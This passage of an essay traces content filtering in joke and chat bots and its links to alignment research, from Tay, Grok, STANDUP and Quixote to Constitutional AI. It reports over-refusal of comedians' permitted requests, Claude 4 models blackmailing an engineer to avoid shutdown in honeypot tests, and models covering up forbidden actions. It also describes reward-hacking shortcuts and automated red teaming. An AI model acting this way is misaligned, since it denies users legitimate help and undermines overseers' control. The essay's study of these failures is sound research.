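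Offensive text is different, because a model needs to know about prejudice to recognise offensive text. A chatbot that had never read anything about Hitler would not know what was wrong with the sentence about his father. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training small models on C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan. A moderate amount of 4chan made the models more toxic at first but easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards, and the final result was better than with clean data alone. This may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger. It fits the 2018 recommendation by Schlesinger and colleagues to train chatbots on many kinds of conversation about race instead of deleting the subject.

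Kazemi's filter and the one used to make C4 are parallel developments. They used different word lists, and website operators had been blocking rude words since the 1990s, so neither filter needed the other. Schlesinger and colleagues cite wordfilter, but as an example of what chatbot designers should move beyond.

### Grok repeats the experiment

In July 2025 another chatbot praised Hitler on the same website, by then renamed X. Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who mention its account. On 8 July it began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

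On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions. The update had been active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online. It instructed Grok to speak plainly without fear of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI said that when the post was extremist, Grok prioritised matching it over following its own values.

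Grok's fault was harder to filter than Tay's. Tay repeated sentences that users gave it, while Grok copied users' attitude and could express it in words nobody had typed. A list that matched only whole words would have missed "MechaHitler". Kazemi's substring rule, which he had justified by pointing to new compound words, would have caught it if "Hitler" was on the list. Neither kind of list would have caught the remarks about surnames.

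Microsoft had mainly blamed the people who attacked Tay, while xAI mainly blamed its own instructions to Grok, although Musk also said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. xAI's explanation is more useful to other developers because the company quoted the lines it blamed. But the explanation is incomplete, because telling a chatbot to be blunt and match people's tone does not obviously lead to praise for Hitler, and xAI published no experiment showing that those lines were enough to cause it.

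Two months earlier, xAI had also announced a round-the-clock monitoring team, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The faulty update in July still ran for 16 hours. Watching and deleting worked for Dubbin because Olivia Taters was slow and had a small audience.

### Testing before release, and not releasing

Kazemi had told Jeong that Tay's makers should have "run a million iterations" and skimmed as many as they could, looking for problems to design out. This works well for a bot like Two Headlines, which takes no input from its audience. With Tay, the results would have depended on who was typing. A million friendly conversations might never have included anyone telling it to repeat a slur, and Microsoft's own tests apparently hadn't. Reading a million replies at five seconds each would also take one person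 about 58 days nonstop.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind addressed both problems in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used one language model to generate roughly half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged more than 18,000 of the answers as offensive. They also trained the questioning model to ask questions that were more likely to provoke such answers. This is close to Kazemi's suggestion, with adversarial questions and automated reading, although the classifier can miss whatever it hasn't learned to recognise.

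The paper opens with Lee's sentence about Microsoft's "critical oversight" and uses Tay as its first example of why pre-release testing is necessary. Such testing is therefore a case of *documented descent* from Tay, but not from the bot makers, whose advice the paper does not cite. The Grok case also shows that developers need to repeat the tests whenever they change a model's instructions, because a few new lines can invalidate the earlier results.

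The bot makers' last resort was not to make a bot at all. MIT Technology Review's *How to make a chatbot that isn't racist or sexist* likewise said that developers of products based on GPT-3 should sometimes realise "that the app shouldn't be built". Large AI developers have more often delayed a release than abandoned a system. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, the model later used for *AI Dungeon 2*, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

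Delaying a release resembles what Higgins did, though there is no documented link between the two. But Higgins could drop his bot knowing that nobody else was likely to build it. By the time OpenAI released GPT-2, other people had already made similar models, so withholding it any longer would have protected the public very little. O'Leary's argument that a bot which doesn't exist harms no one is sound when nobody else would build the bot.

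## Joke and metaphor generators that judge their own output

Several years before Darius Kazemi shared his list of banned words, researchers at three Scottish universities needed a similar list for STANDUP, a program that helped children make up jokes. The children had conditions such as cerebral palsy that impaired their speech. When it announced the software, the University of Dundee said many of them relied on speech technology like Stephen Hawking's.

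Such a device speaks words and phrases that somebody has stored in it, so a child can only replay a joke that a carer has stored. O'Mara, Waller and colleagues (2006) argue in *Designing and evaluating joke-building software for AAC users* that telling jokes is good practice for conversation, because a riddle has fixed turns and a punchline. They wanted these children to be able to invent their own jokes.

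### A shout with a window

STANDUP took its method from JAPE, a research program that Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie described in 1994. It has 11 patterns for riddles and a large dictionary that records how words sound and how their meanings are related. Manurung, Ritchie and colleagues, in *The Construction of a Pun Generator for Language Skills Development*, work through an example:

1. One pattern calls for a two-word noun whose second word sounds like a different noun. The program finds "computer screen", because "screen" sounds roughly like "scream".
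2. It swaps the two words to get the answer, "a computer scream".
3. It looks up a part of a computer screen and finds "window", then looks up another word for a scream and finds "shout".
4. It puts these into a template that begins "What do you call", which gives "What do you call a shout with a window?"

Other entries in the dictionary give other versions of the same joke, such as one about a cry that has pixels.

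The program cannot tell whether a riddle is funny, and no theory of humour was precise enough to turn into code. The researchers therefore looked at bad jokes and blocked whatever had produced them. An early version produced the riddle "What do you get when you cross a school principal with a rule?" with the answer "a principal principle". The answer repeats a word from the question, so they banned answers that share a root with the question. Another riddle crossed an aristocracy with "a quality" to get "a nobility mobility", so they removed some of the vaguest words.

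Ritchie, Manurung and colleagues (2007), in *A practical application of computational humour*, note that such changes would improve the program's marks on several of Ritchie's criteria for creativity, which measure the share of output that is good. The program can therefore score better without writing a better joke. In one respect, STANDUP's jokes are probably worse than JAPE's. The joke with the highest rating in an earlier test of JAPE explained how leaves differ from cars: "One you brush and rake, the other you rush and brake". STANDUP can't make such jokes because they need facts about which nouns go with which verbs, which Binsted had compiled by hand.

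### Rude words and hard words

JAPE had no filter for bad language. It once produced "What do you call a capable seed? An able semen." For STANDUP, the researchers searched the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* for every entry marked as coarse slang or racially offensive, added a few words they thought teachers would dislike, and barred the program from using them. This is inner regulation, because the program never builds a joke around a banned word.

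They also had to keep out words that the children wouldn't know. JAPE had produced a joke about crossing a vitellus with a saddlery to get "a yolk yoke", which would baffle most adults. The dictionary's frequency counts were a poor guide to which words were common enough to use, because they came from texts that were nothing like a child's conversation. "Baker", "onion" and "sleepy" didn't appear in those texts, while "polynomial" scored quite high.

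A word may also have both a familiar and an obscure meaning. A child probably knows "argument" as a quarrel but not as a term in mathematics. The researchers therefore rated the familiarity of each meaning rather than each spelling. They combined several sources, including picture symbols made for communication aids and a list of words for testing children's spelling, giving priority to those they trusted most. A teacher could adjust how unfamiliar a word was allowed to be.

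One teacher still objected to the riddle "What do you call a queer rabbit? A funny bunny." The program had presumably used "queer" in its older sense of "odd", as a synonym for "funny". The researchers described the riddle's words as quite innocent. Nothing on their blacklist would have blocked it, and adding "queer" would also have removed a word that many people use to describe themselves.

### Nine children and a joke machine

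The researchers tried STANDUP with nine pupils with cerebral palsy, aged 8 to 12, at a special school in Scotland. Over ten weeks, the children learned to use the program, then made jokes with help, and then with as little help as possible. They enjoyed it, told the jokes to their families and posted favourites for a class project. Some started conversations for the first time. One child's parents had opposed a speech device because they feared it would hold back natural speech, but changed their minds after seeing the child tell jokes. An older boy complained that the jokes were poor.

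The children's average score on a vocabulary test rose by 4.1 points out of 27. There was no comparison group, so practice at the test or ordinary schooling could explain the increase. Manurung and colleagues say it is hard to infer much from it. The children's scores on a rhyming test didn't improve, though six of the nine had scored above 80 percent from the start. The trial is good evidence that the children could use the program and liked it. It didn't test the filters, and nobody counted how many unsuitable jokes got through.

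A later account of the trial, *Evaluating the STANDUP Pun Generating Software with Children with Cerebral Palsy* (2009), suggests connecting the program to an online dictionary for when a child meets a new word. Letting children look up some hard words would be better than hiding them, especially in software meant to teach language.

Researchers still build on this work in communication aids. *Why So Serious?* (2024) describes tools that use large language models to help people who use these aids make funny remarks at the right moment, and it cites early work on generating puns for children. No link is known between STANDUP's blacklist and the filters on language models, so for alignment research the blacklist is a *parallel*, like Kazemi's.

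### Offence without an offensive word

Unlike STANDUP, which used a dictionary made by professionals, Tony Veale's Twitter bots got their material from the web. One of them, ReadMeLikeABot, recommended books to anyone who used a particular hashtag. It searched for comparisons of the form "about as X as Y", which people tend to use for comic exaggeration, and built a joke about a book around each one.

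Veale discusses three of the bot's recommendations. In one, the bot wrote "I only became as emotional as a woman after I read 'Hamlet'". In another, it said that it used to be as charming as a photo album of the Holocaust until it read a novel by Amy Tan. It posted both, and the second started a friendly conversation about books. The third compared the bot's former compassion to rape. The bot's list of blocked words contained that word, so the bot never posted the joke.

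No reasonable list would have caught the sentence about *Hamlet*, because "emotional" and "woman" are ordinary words. The offence comes from the comparison. "As tall as a giraffe" works only if giraffes are a standard example of tallness, and "as emotional as a woman" likewise treats women as the standard example of being emotional and hints that this is a failing. The bot could have written "as emotional as an opera" without insulting anyone.

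A longer list doesn't help much, because there are far more combinations than words. A vocabulary of 1,000 harmless words contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Somebody would have to decide which of these combinations could be insulting, and most of the pairs would be insulting only in certain sentences. "Emotional" and "woman", for example, can appear together in a sentence that objects to the stereotype.

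A message can cause offence because of who receives it and when, even if the text is harmless. Veale describes a bot called StealthMountain that looked for people who had written "sneak peak" and told them "I think you mean 'sneak peek'". The advice was correct and polite, but people called the bot a busybody and a "spelling fascist". Another bot, EnjoyTheMovie, told people how films ended just when they were likely to go and see them. A filter that checked only the text would have let these messages through, however accurately it interpreted the words.

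Word filters also flag output that is fairly harmless. Veale's BotOnBotAction painted abstract pictures inspired by well-known Twitter users and gave the colours silly names. One picture had "goofy redneck-red, foolish ass-brown and laid-back Lebowski-weed-green", the last a reference to the film *The Big Lebowski*. At worst, this was a mild insult to one person. Twitter suspended the bot for hateful conduct and sent a notice listing grounds from race to serious disease, without specifying which applied.

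Veale suspects that the words "redneck", "ass" and "weed" were to blame, though plenty of other tweets contained them. He also suggests that platforms are vague about their decisions because a useful explanation would reveal which words are on their secret lists, and anyone who knows the words can avoid them.

### Ethics as a matter of taste

Veale thought that generators needed a moral imagination of their own, and cited a 2018 proposal by Ventura and Gates called *Ethics as Aesthetic*. Creative programs often produce many candidates and keep those that score well for quality. Ventura and Gates proposed choosing a program's behaviour in the same way, by generating several possible actions and scoring them with an ethical theory.

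Suppose ReadMeLikeABot is evaluating the joke about *Hamlet*. The joke might be acceptable under a theory that adds up everyone's pleasure and pain. If 1,000 readers each gain one point of amusement and 50 women each lose ten points, the total is 1,000 − 500 = 500, compared with zero for saying nothing. Under a theory that forbids demeaning people, the joke would be unacceptable however many readers laughed. Ventura and Gates looked at several classical theories and concluded that choosing among them was fraught.

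They therefore suggested a second level, where another creative program would invent sets of ethical principles and judge each set on qualities such as novelty, usefulness, fairness, breadth of application and clarity. Somebody would still have to tell the program what counts as fair, so the difficulty remains.

Ventura returned to the idea four years later with a different co-author, Brown. In *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, they tried to judge ethical systems by a mathematical measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest programs for producing an object take to run. A page of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it at once. A short legal code that settles thousands of old cases might be deep, because it would take a lot of work to find.

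Brown and Ventura then raise serious objections to their own approach:

- No program can calculate logical depth in general. A charlatan could also add pointless steps to the reasoning behind a legal code to make it seem deep, and there may be no practical way to find out.
- A program trained on the laws of a slave-owning society might produce a compact, original and consistent code for deciding who owns whom. Nothing in the measure would lead it to question slavery.
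- A criminal code that gives every sentence in weeks is almost exactly as complex as one that gives the same numbers in days, but its punishments are seven times as long. A property code that reverses every verdict also scores about the same as the original.

They could prevent the last kind of error by accepting only codes that agree with past decisions. But this would rule out much of the novelty they wanted, and it would work poorly in a society whose past decisions upheld slavery. They conclude that a beautiful argument for a monstrous conclusion is worthless, and that a program also needs standards specific to ethics, such as fairness.

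*Ethics as Aesthetic* (2018) acknowledges that it has no practical implementation and largely leaves building one to future work. It suggests giving simulated self-driving cars different ethical systems and comparing the results. The paper offers a way of thinking about the problem, but no experiment shows whether its approach would have kept the joke about *Hamlet* off Twitter.

### Asking ChatGPT what is wrong with a joke

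Large language models gave Veale something closer to a working critic. In early 2023, he showed ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, some of his bots' output and two jokes from Reddit. He usually presented them as remarks by a friend or a stranger, and sometimes asked it to rate how offensive they were from 0 to 10.

| What Veale showed ChatGPT | What it said was wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about *Hamlet* | Possibly a generalisation about women | None given |
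| The Holocaust photo album | Could trivialise an atrocity | None given |
| The colour names | Derogatory words, stereotypes and a joke about drugs | 6 or 7 |
| A joke implying that Black men don't provide for their families | Relies on a racial stereotype | None given |
| A joke about potatoes killing an Irishman | Makes light of the Irish famine | 8 or 9 |

A word list would miss the potato joke, which contains no rude word and doesn't mention the famine, but ChatGPT connected the joke to the famine when Veale asked why it was hurtful. Veale, who is Irish, disagreed with the rating but respected the reasoning. He values this kind of disagreement because he thinks a program should discuss a doubtful joke with the people it might offend, and a bare refusal gives them nothing to discuss.

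The test is too small to show that ChatGPT could do the job. It used one model and five examples, all of which Veale chose because somebody might take offence at them. It included no harmless sentences, so a program that flagged every sentence as offensive would have done equally well. In several cases, Veale also asked directly whether the remark was offensive, which invites a yes.

Veale says that ChatGPT's rating of 6 or 7 for the colour names may seem high but matches Twitter's decision to punish the bot. He had just criticised that decision, so the match may only mean that ChatGPT and Twitter were oversensitive to the same words. A proper test would mix offensive sentences with innocent ones that use the same vocabulary, and compare the model's ratings with those of many people. Models newer than GPT-3.5 would probably explain the jokes better, but they would need the same test.

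### Criticism by written principles

By the time Veale tried this, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had already used a model's criticism of its own answers to train it. Their method, which *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced, begins like this:

1. The model answers a prompt that somebody wrote to provoke a harmful reply. The prompts came from earlier red teaming.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in light of it.
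3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, with a new principle each time.
4. The developers train the model on the final versions.

In a later stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles (the "constitution" in the name), and its choices train a preference model. This is RLHF with a model instead of people judging harmfulness. Sometimes the model wrote a criticism when it should have written a revision.

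Veale wanted a critic to examine each joke before a bot posted it, which is outer regulation. In Constitutional AI, the criticism happens during training, so the model learns to write answers that would pass and normally responds without a critic afterward. This saves time but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer would pass. The critic is also the same model as the writer, so if it fails to detect the sexism in the sentence about *Hamlet*, that sexism won't prompt a rewrite.

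The method has other drawbacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that it makes models substantially less harmful but also less helpful. Small models can get worse when they train on so much machine-written text, as happened with a version of Meta's Llama 3.

Developers continued to use written principles in 2025 and 2026. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which is far longer than the original 16 principles and explains the reasons for its guidance. Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Anthropic has also used a separate constitution, about dangerous weapons, to train classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's replies. These classifiers are much closer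 to the critic Veale had in mind, because they work while the model is in use.

Constitutional AI resembles the first level of *Ethics as Aesthetic*, in which a program produces candidates that are compared using a set of principles. No citation of Ventura and Gates has turned up in the Constitutional AI paper, and the method grew out of Anthropic's own work on RLHF and red teaming, so the verdict is *parallel*. Veale's test came too late to have influenced the method. The second level, at which a program would invent the ethical theory, has *no uptake* in companies' use of Constitutional AI. Anthropic asks its models to comment on its constitution, but people decide what goes into it.

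### Comedians and cautious models

A model that evaluates its own jokes can also be too strict, and comedians are well placed to notice. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops for 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten online. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

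Most participants thought the jokes were bad. One compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The models averaged 54.6 out of 100 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

The complaints about moderation were more serious. One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, and the model replied that it was "committed to fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". Another then asked for a monologue from the point of view of a white man and got one. A third could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to discuss the subject. A writer of dark comedy said the model stopped helping because it seemed to treat the material as a sign of suicidal thoughts.

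These refusals were presumably meant to protect those groups. But a model that avoids jokes about Asian women also refuses to help an Asian woman joke about her own life, while white men can still get help joking about theirs. The comedians described this as censorship. Kazemi's filter had the same problem with Pakistan, but it only discarded generated sentences, whereas the model refused a person's request.

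The study can't show how common such refusals were, because the researchers didn't run matched requests for different groups many times and count the results. Two of the researchers also perform comedy with AI. The comedians were more open to AI than most, which the researchers expected to make the ratings kinder. The models date from 2023 and didn't include Claude, so the complaints are not direct evidence about Constitutional AI.

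One comedian argued that a writer needs less moderation because "A writer is going to moderate themselves". This is a good argument when an adult professional reads every line before an audience hears it, since the writer already filters the system's output. It wouldn't have worked for STANDUP, whose users were children, or for a bot that posts without anyone checking.

Mirowski and colleagues suggest letting performers control the filters and training models on the values of particular communities instead of a single global standard. They mention an experiment in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a constitution. They also raise an objection to their proposal. An audience may accept a reclaimed slur from a comedian who belongs to the group it once insulted, but a language model belongs to no such group, so the same joke may be unacceptable coming from the model. Their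 citation of Binsted and Ritchie's 1994 paper on JAPE links early joke generators to alignment research, though it concerns making jokes, not filtering them.

Developers have since relaxed some of their rules. In February 2025 OpenAI revised its published guidelines to let its models write some kinds of sensitive material in creative contexts, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction as a failure. Neither company presented its change as a response to the comedians. A model that follows the new rules could still be more cautious with a monologue about Asian women than with one about white men. Developers would have to compare its responses to both requests to find out.

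## Teaching agents acceptable behaviour through stories: Scheherazade and Quixote

STANDUP's blacklist and Anthropic's constitution both depended on people writing down what was unacceptable. Mark Riedl thought programs could learn some of this from stories. He had earlier worked on narrative mediation, the method that makes the guard's gun jam. Almost anyone can describe a visit to a pharmacy, even though few people could write out every rule for one. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, Riedl and colleagues built Scheherazade, which learned from such descriptions how familiar events usually go. They then built Quixote, which used stories to train agents (programs that choose actions in an environment).

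### Merging many accounts into one graph

Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2013), in *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, did without the usual hand-written story world by asking many people online for short accounts of the same event. Scheherazade merged the accounts into a plot graph in roughly three steps:

1. It grouped sentences with similar meanings, such as "John waits in line" and "John joins the queue". Each group became one event, and the program dropped sentences that fitted no group.
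2. It checked which events usually came before which others, and recorded the orders that were consistent enough.
3. It looked for events that were common separately but hardly ever appeared in the same account, and recorded that each excluded the other.

Suppose ten people describe a trip to the pharmacy. Nine mention waiting before paying, and one mentions it only at the end. The program records that waiting comes first. If six say John paid in cash, four say he paid by card, and nobody says both, it records cash and card as alternatives. It can then generate any story that follows the recorded order and uses only one of the alternatives, including stories that none of the ten people wrote.

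Li and colleagues found that the program's stories were about as good as simple stories by untrained people. That is a modest standard, but the program started with no knowledge of the topic. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, by Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, describes using such graphs for stories that a player can take part in.

A plot graph records manners as well as facts. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues give the examples of ordering drinks before food in a restaurant and buying popcorn before finding a seat in a cinema. A robot that did these things in the wrong order would confuse the people around it.

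### Turning stories into rewards

Riedl and Brent Harrison introduced Quixote in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) as a step towards aligning AI with human values. Programmers can't list every harmful thing an AI might do, so Riedl and Harrison wanted it to learn a culture's unspoken values from that culture's stories.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain that Quixote starts with stories that Scheherazade's method has cleaned up and arranges them as a tree, in which each path from the root is an acceptable sequence of events. The agent then learns by trial and error. It earns a reward and moves along the tree whenever it does something that matches the next event on a path, and it receives a small penalty for any other step.

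Keeping track of the agent's place in the tree prevents it from collecting the same reward repeatedly. People in these stories often enter and leave buildings, so an agent rewarded every time it entered the bank could walk in and out forever.

The size of each reward depends on the share of stories that contain the event. In a simplified example, the agent gets 20 points for bringing medicine home and loses 1 point for every step. Stealing the medicine takes four steps: going in, taking it, leaving and walking home. An honest trip adds two more, waiting in line and paying. With a basic reward of 10, waiting earns 8 points because eight of ten stories mention it, and paying earns 10 because all ten do.

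| | Steal | Wait and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the medicine home | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of steps | −4 | −6 |
| **Total without stories** | **16** | **14** |
| Reward for waiting | 0 | 8 |
| Reward for paying | 0 | 10 |
| **Total with stories** | **16** | **32** |

Without the stories, the agent steals because stealing is quicker. With them, it waits and pays.

One weakness is that the reward depends on how often people mention a step, which is a poor guide to how much the step matters. Harrison and colleagues note that people may leave out steps they consider obvious, and paying is an obvious step. If only one writer in ten mentioned waiting and nobody mentioned paying, the honest trip would be worth 14 + 1 = 15 points and the agent would go back to stealing.

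### Pharmacy World

Harrison and colleagues tested Quixote in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home either weak drugs or, preferably, strong ones, which it could buy only with a prescription. Each medical examination had a 25 percent chance of ending without a prescription. The agent could also steal.

The researchers wrote the 213 stories themselves and matched each event to an action by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a program could learn from stories by strangers. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole anything. It went to the clinic, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, which should happen about one time in 16, it bought the weak drugs.

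Next, 83 people watched pairs of recordings and said which agent behaved more like a human. Each pair showed the Quixote agent and either an agent rewarded only for getting home with drugs or one that copied what the majority of three human players had done.

| Quixote agent compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded only for the drugs | 74 | 20 | 14 |
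| Agent copied from human players | 14 | 42 | 35 |

Viewers clearly preferred Quixote to the agent whose only goal was to get the drugs. They preferred the human copy to Quixote, probably because people who failed to get a prescription kept trying before doing anything else, while Quixote stopped at the bank on the way because that was efficient.

The judgements were noisy, though. Quixote and the human copy behaved identically when the first examination succeeded, but participants still called one of them more humanlike in 12 of 33 answers.

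The most informative tests were those Quixote failed. Harrison and colleagues deleted one event at a time from the tree, to simulate a program that could not match part of a story to any action the agent could take. Most deletions made no difference, but the agent stole when they deleted the event for withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

Harrison and colleagues also let a program match events to actions by comparing word vectors. It matched "Buy Strong Drugs" to both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which is stealing if the agent hasn't asked for them first. Unless the reward for purchasing made up for the extra step, the agent picked up the drugs and left. The researchers concluded that someone has to tune the rewards precisely wherever an unacceptable shortcut exists, which requires knowing about the shortcut.

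In remarks quoted in a LessWrong link post about the 2016 paper, Riedl acknowledged that Quixote had not learned the rule "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories. That preference lasts only as long as the honest route scores higher, whereas a person who believes that stealing is wrong will usually still believe it when the queue gets longer.

### Goofus and Gallant

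Quixote learned from stories that people had written for the purpose, and commissioning stories is expensive. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, looked for existing stories that already showed which behaviour was acceptable. They found *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly in the same sort of situation, so the character's name labels the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

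The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older strips because manners had changed. They replaced the names with pronouns, trained several programs on half the sentences and tested them on the rest. The best program was based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It labelled 90.8 percent of the test sentences correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task averaged 81.8 percent.

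The program had been trained on nearly 700 sentences from the same comic and may have learned what its writers tended to have Goofus do, while the people had to rely on their own ideas about manners. The result therefore doesn't show that the program was a better judge of behaviour than people.

Frazier and colleagues tested whether what the programs had learned carried over to events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and to plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek*. Paid workers supplied the labels. The first column of figures below gives the score for always choosing the more common label. This score is not in the study but was calculated from its reported precision and recall.

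| Sentences from | Always the common label | BERT, trained on the comic | XLNet, trained on the comic | BERT, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 51% | 91% | 85% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74% | 54% | 84% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65% | 73% | 87% |

On *Plotto*, BERT got no more answers right than a program that gave every sentence the same label, although Frazier and colleagues describe the results for new material as high accuracy. BERT had still learned something, because it found about half of the rarer kind of sentence, and the program would have found none. XLNet, a similar model, did better than BERT on science fiction and much worse on *Plotto*. Both models improved a great deal with some labelled examples from the new material, but learning from the comic was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

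The tests also left out hard cases that an agent in the real world would have to handle. Five workers labelled each event, and the researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed too much. This removed 345 of 900 events from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science fiction.

### Villains, cultures and customs

Many criminals in stories succeed, so an agent that imitates stories may learn the wrong lesson. Riedl answered this concern in an interview with Vice, saying that stories supply "a lot of examples of good guys and bad guys" and that nobody has a better collection of moral and immoral behaviour. Georgia Tech announced the work in February 2016, under the same title as the paper, and explained that Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist rather than the antagonist.

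This works for a comic in which the hero is always Gallant. But one of Scheherazade's plot graphs came from accounts of a bank robbery, with the robber as the main character. Quixote would have rewarded an agent for following that graph just as it rewarded one for buying medicine. Somebody has to choose the stories or label the characters first, and a malicious person could deliberately do this badly. Frazier and colleagues admit that swapping the labels for Goofus and Gallant would train a program to prefer bad behaviour. They say their method is meant to give an agent a starting point, and that further examples of good behaviour could correct a bad starting point.

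Another objection is that any set of stories reflects a particular culture. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their program learned Western, specifically American, norms, and say it could be retrained on stories from elsewhere. Riedl went further and argued that an AI ought to adopt the values of a particular society. That may suit a robot in one town's pharmacy, but it doesn't settle what to do when the customers come from several societies, or when a society's stories are cruel. *Plotto* contained so much overt racism and misogyny that the researchers cut it from 1,462 plot events to 900 when they cleaned it up. They could do this only because they already had values that the book lacked.

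The hardest objection to answer is that these programs learn custom rather than right and wrong. A plot graph records paying for medicine in the same way as buying popcorn before sitting down. The workers who labelled *Plotto* were asked to consider whether behaviour would be surprising, and many wrongs surprise nobody. Frazier and colleagues chose to study norms partly because morals are harder to define, and Riedl described Quixote as a primitive first step towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. This defence is reasonable for such robots, since a delivery robot that follows custom will rarely do anything terrible. But it doesn't cover cases where the custom itself is wrong. An ethical theory of the kind Ventura and Gates wanted to score behaviour with could at least criticise the custom in those cases.

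### Stories as tests

Other researchers used stories to measure behaviour rather than teach it. For Jiminy Cricket (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues labelled actions throughout 25 classic text adventures as good or bad, for the player or for others. Such games award points for progress and may not penalise harmful ways of making it, so the labels let the researchers record an agent's misconduct separately from its score. They found that a model trained to recognise immoral actions could steer an agent away from many of them without much loss of progress.

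MACHIAVELLI (2023), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, did this on a larger scale with 134 choose-your-own-adventure games containing more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for behaviour such as deception, physical harm and power-seeking. Agents trained to achieve as much as possible in the games behaved worse than agents that chose at random. Instructing language-model agents to behave morally reduced the harm but usually lowered their scores.

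Both benchmarks reproduce Quixote's pharmacy problem in existing games, which offer far more ways to misbehave. They also avoid part of the villain problem, because a story full of theft is useful for testing whether an agent steals. But people or a model still supply the labels, so the tests reflect somebody's idea of what counts as harm.

### Training Claude on fiction

By 2026 the villain objection had become much more practical. Anthropic had tested models with honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a model that was about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It had probably learned what to expect from science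 fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers therefore trained a version of Claude on different fiction, 14 million tokens of model-written stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, before its ordinary training in conversation. Although the stories were not about blackmail, training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. In a larger experiment that combined stories with documents about the constitution, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

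The researchers also added about 12,000 stories in which the characters set boundaries, handled criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, with the characters' thoughts narrated. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Larger training sets tended to work better, so some of that gain may have come from the extra text. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

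In a separate experiment on the difference between custom and right, the researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Quixote's stories contained actions but no reasons, so they resemble the less effective examples. The comparison is loose, because Quixote could not have understood reasons even if its stories had included them.

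Another drawback of practising on the tests was that it improved Claude's scores on them without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Examples in which Claude advised a person about an ethical dilemma worked about as well on the honeypots with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader assessment.

Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey reports that such training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

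The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found the same narrowness when they trained on situations like the tests, and they warn that their honeypots cover only a few kinds of misconduct. They showed that some stories helped in some situations far from the stories' subject matter. Their evidence comes mostly from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were old models by December. Lindsey's report is a good reason not to assume that the effect extends to everything a newer model might do.

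### How far the citations reach

Scheherazade is a clear case of *documented descent*, because Quixote, which was alignment research from the start, relied on its method for cleaning up stories. The method reached alignment research more easily than most ideas in the earlier cases. Riedl worked on both systems, so the transfer didn't depend on an alignment researcher reading a paper about story generation.

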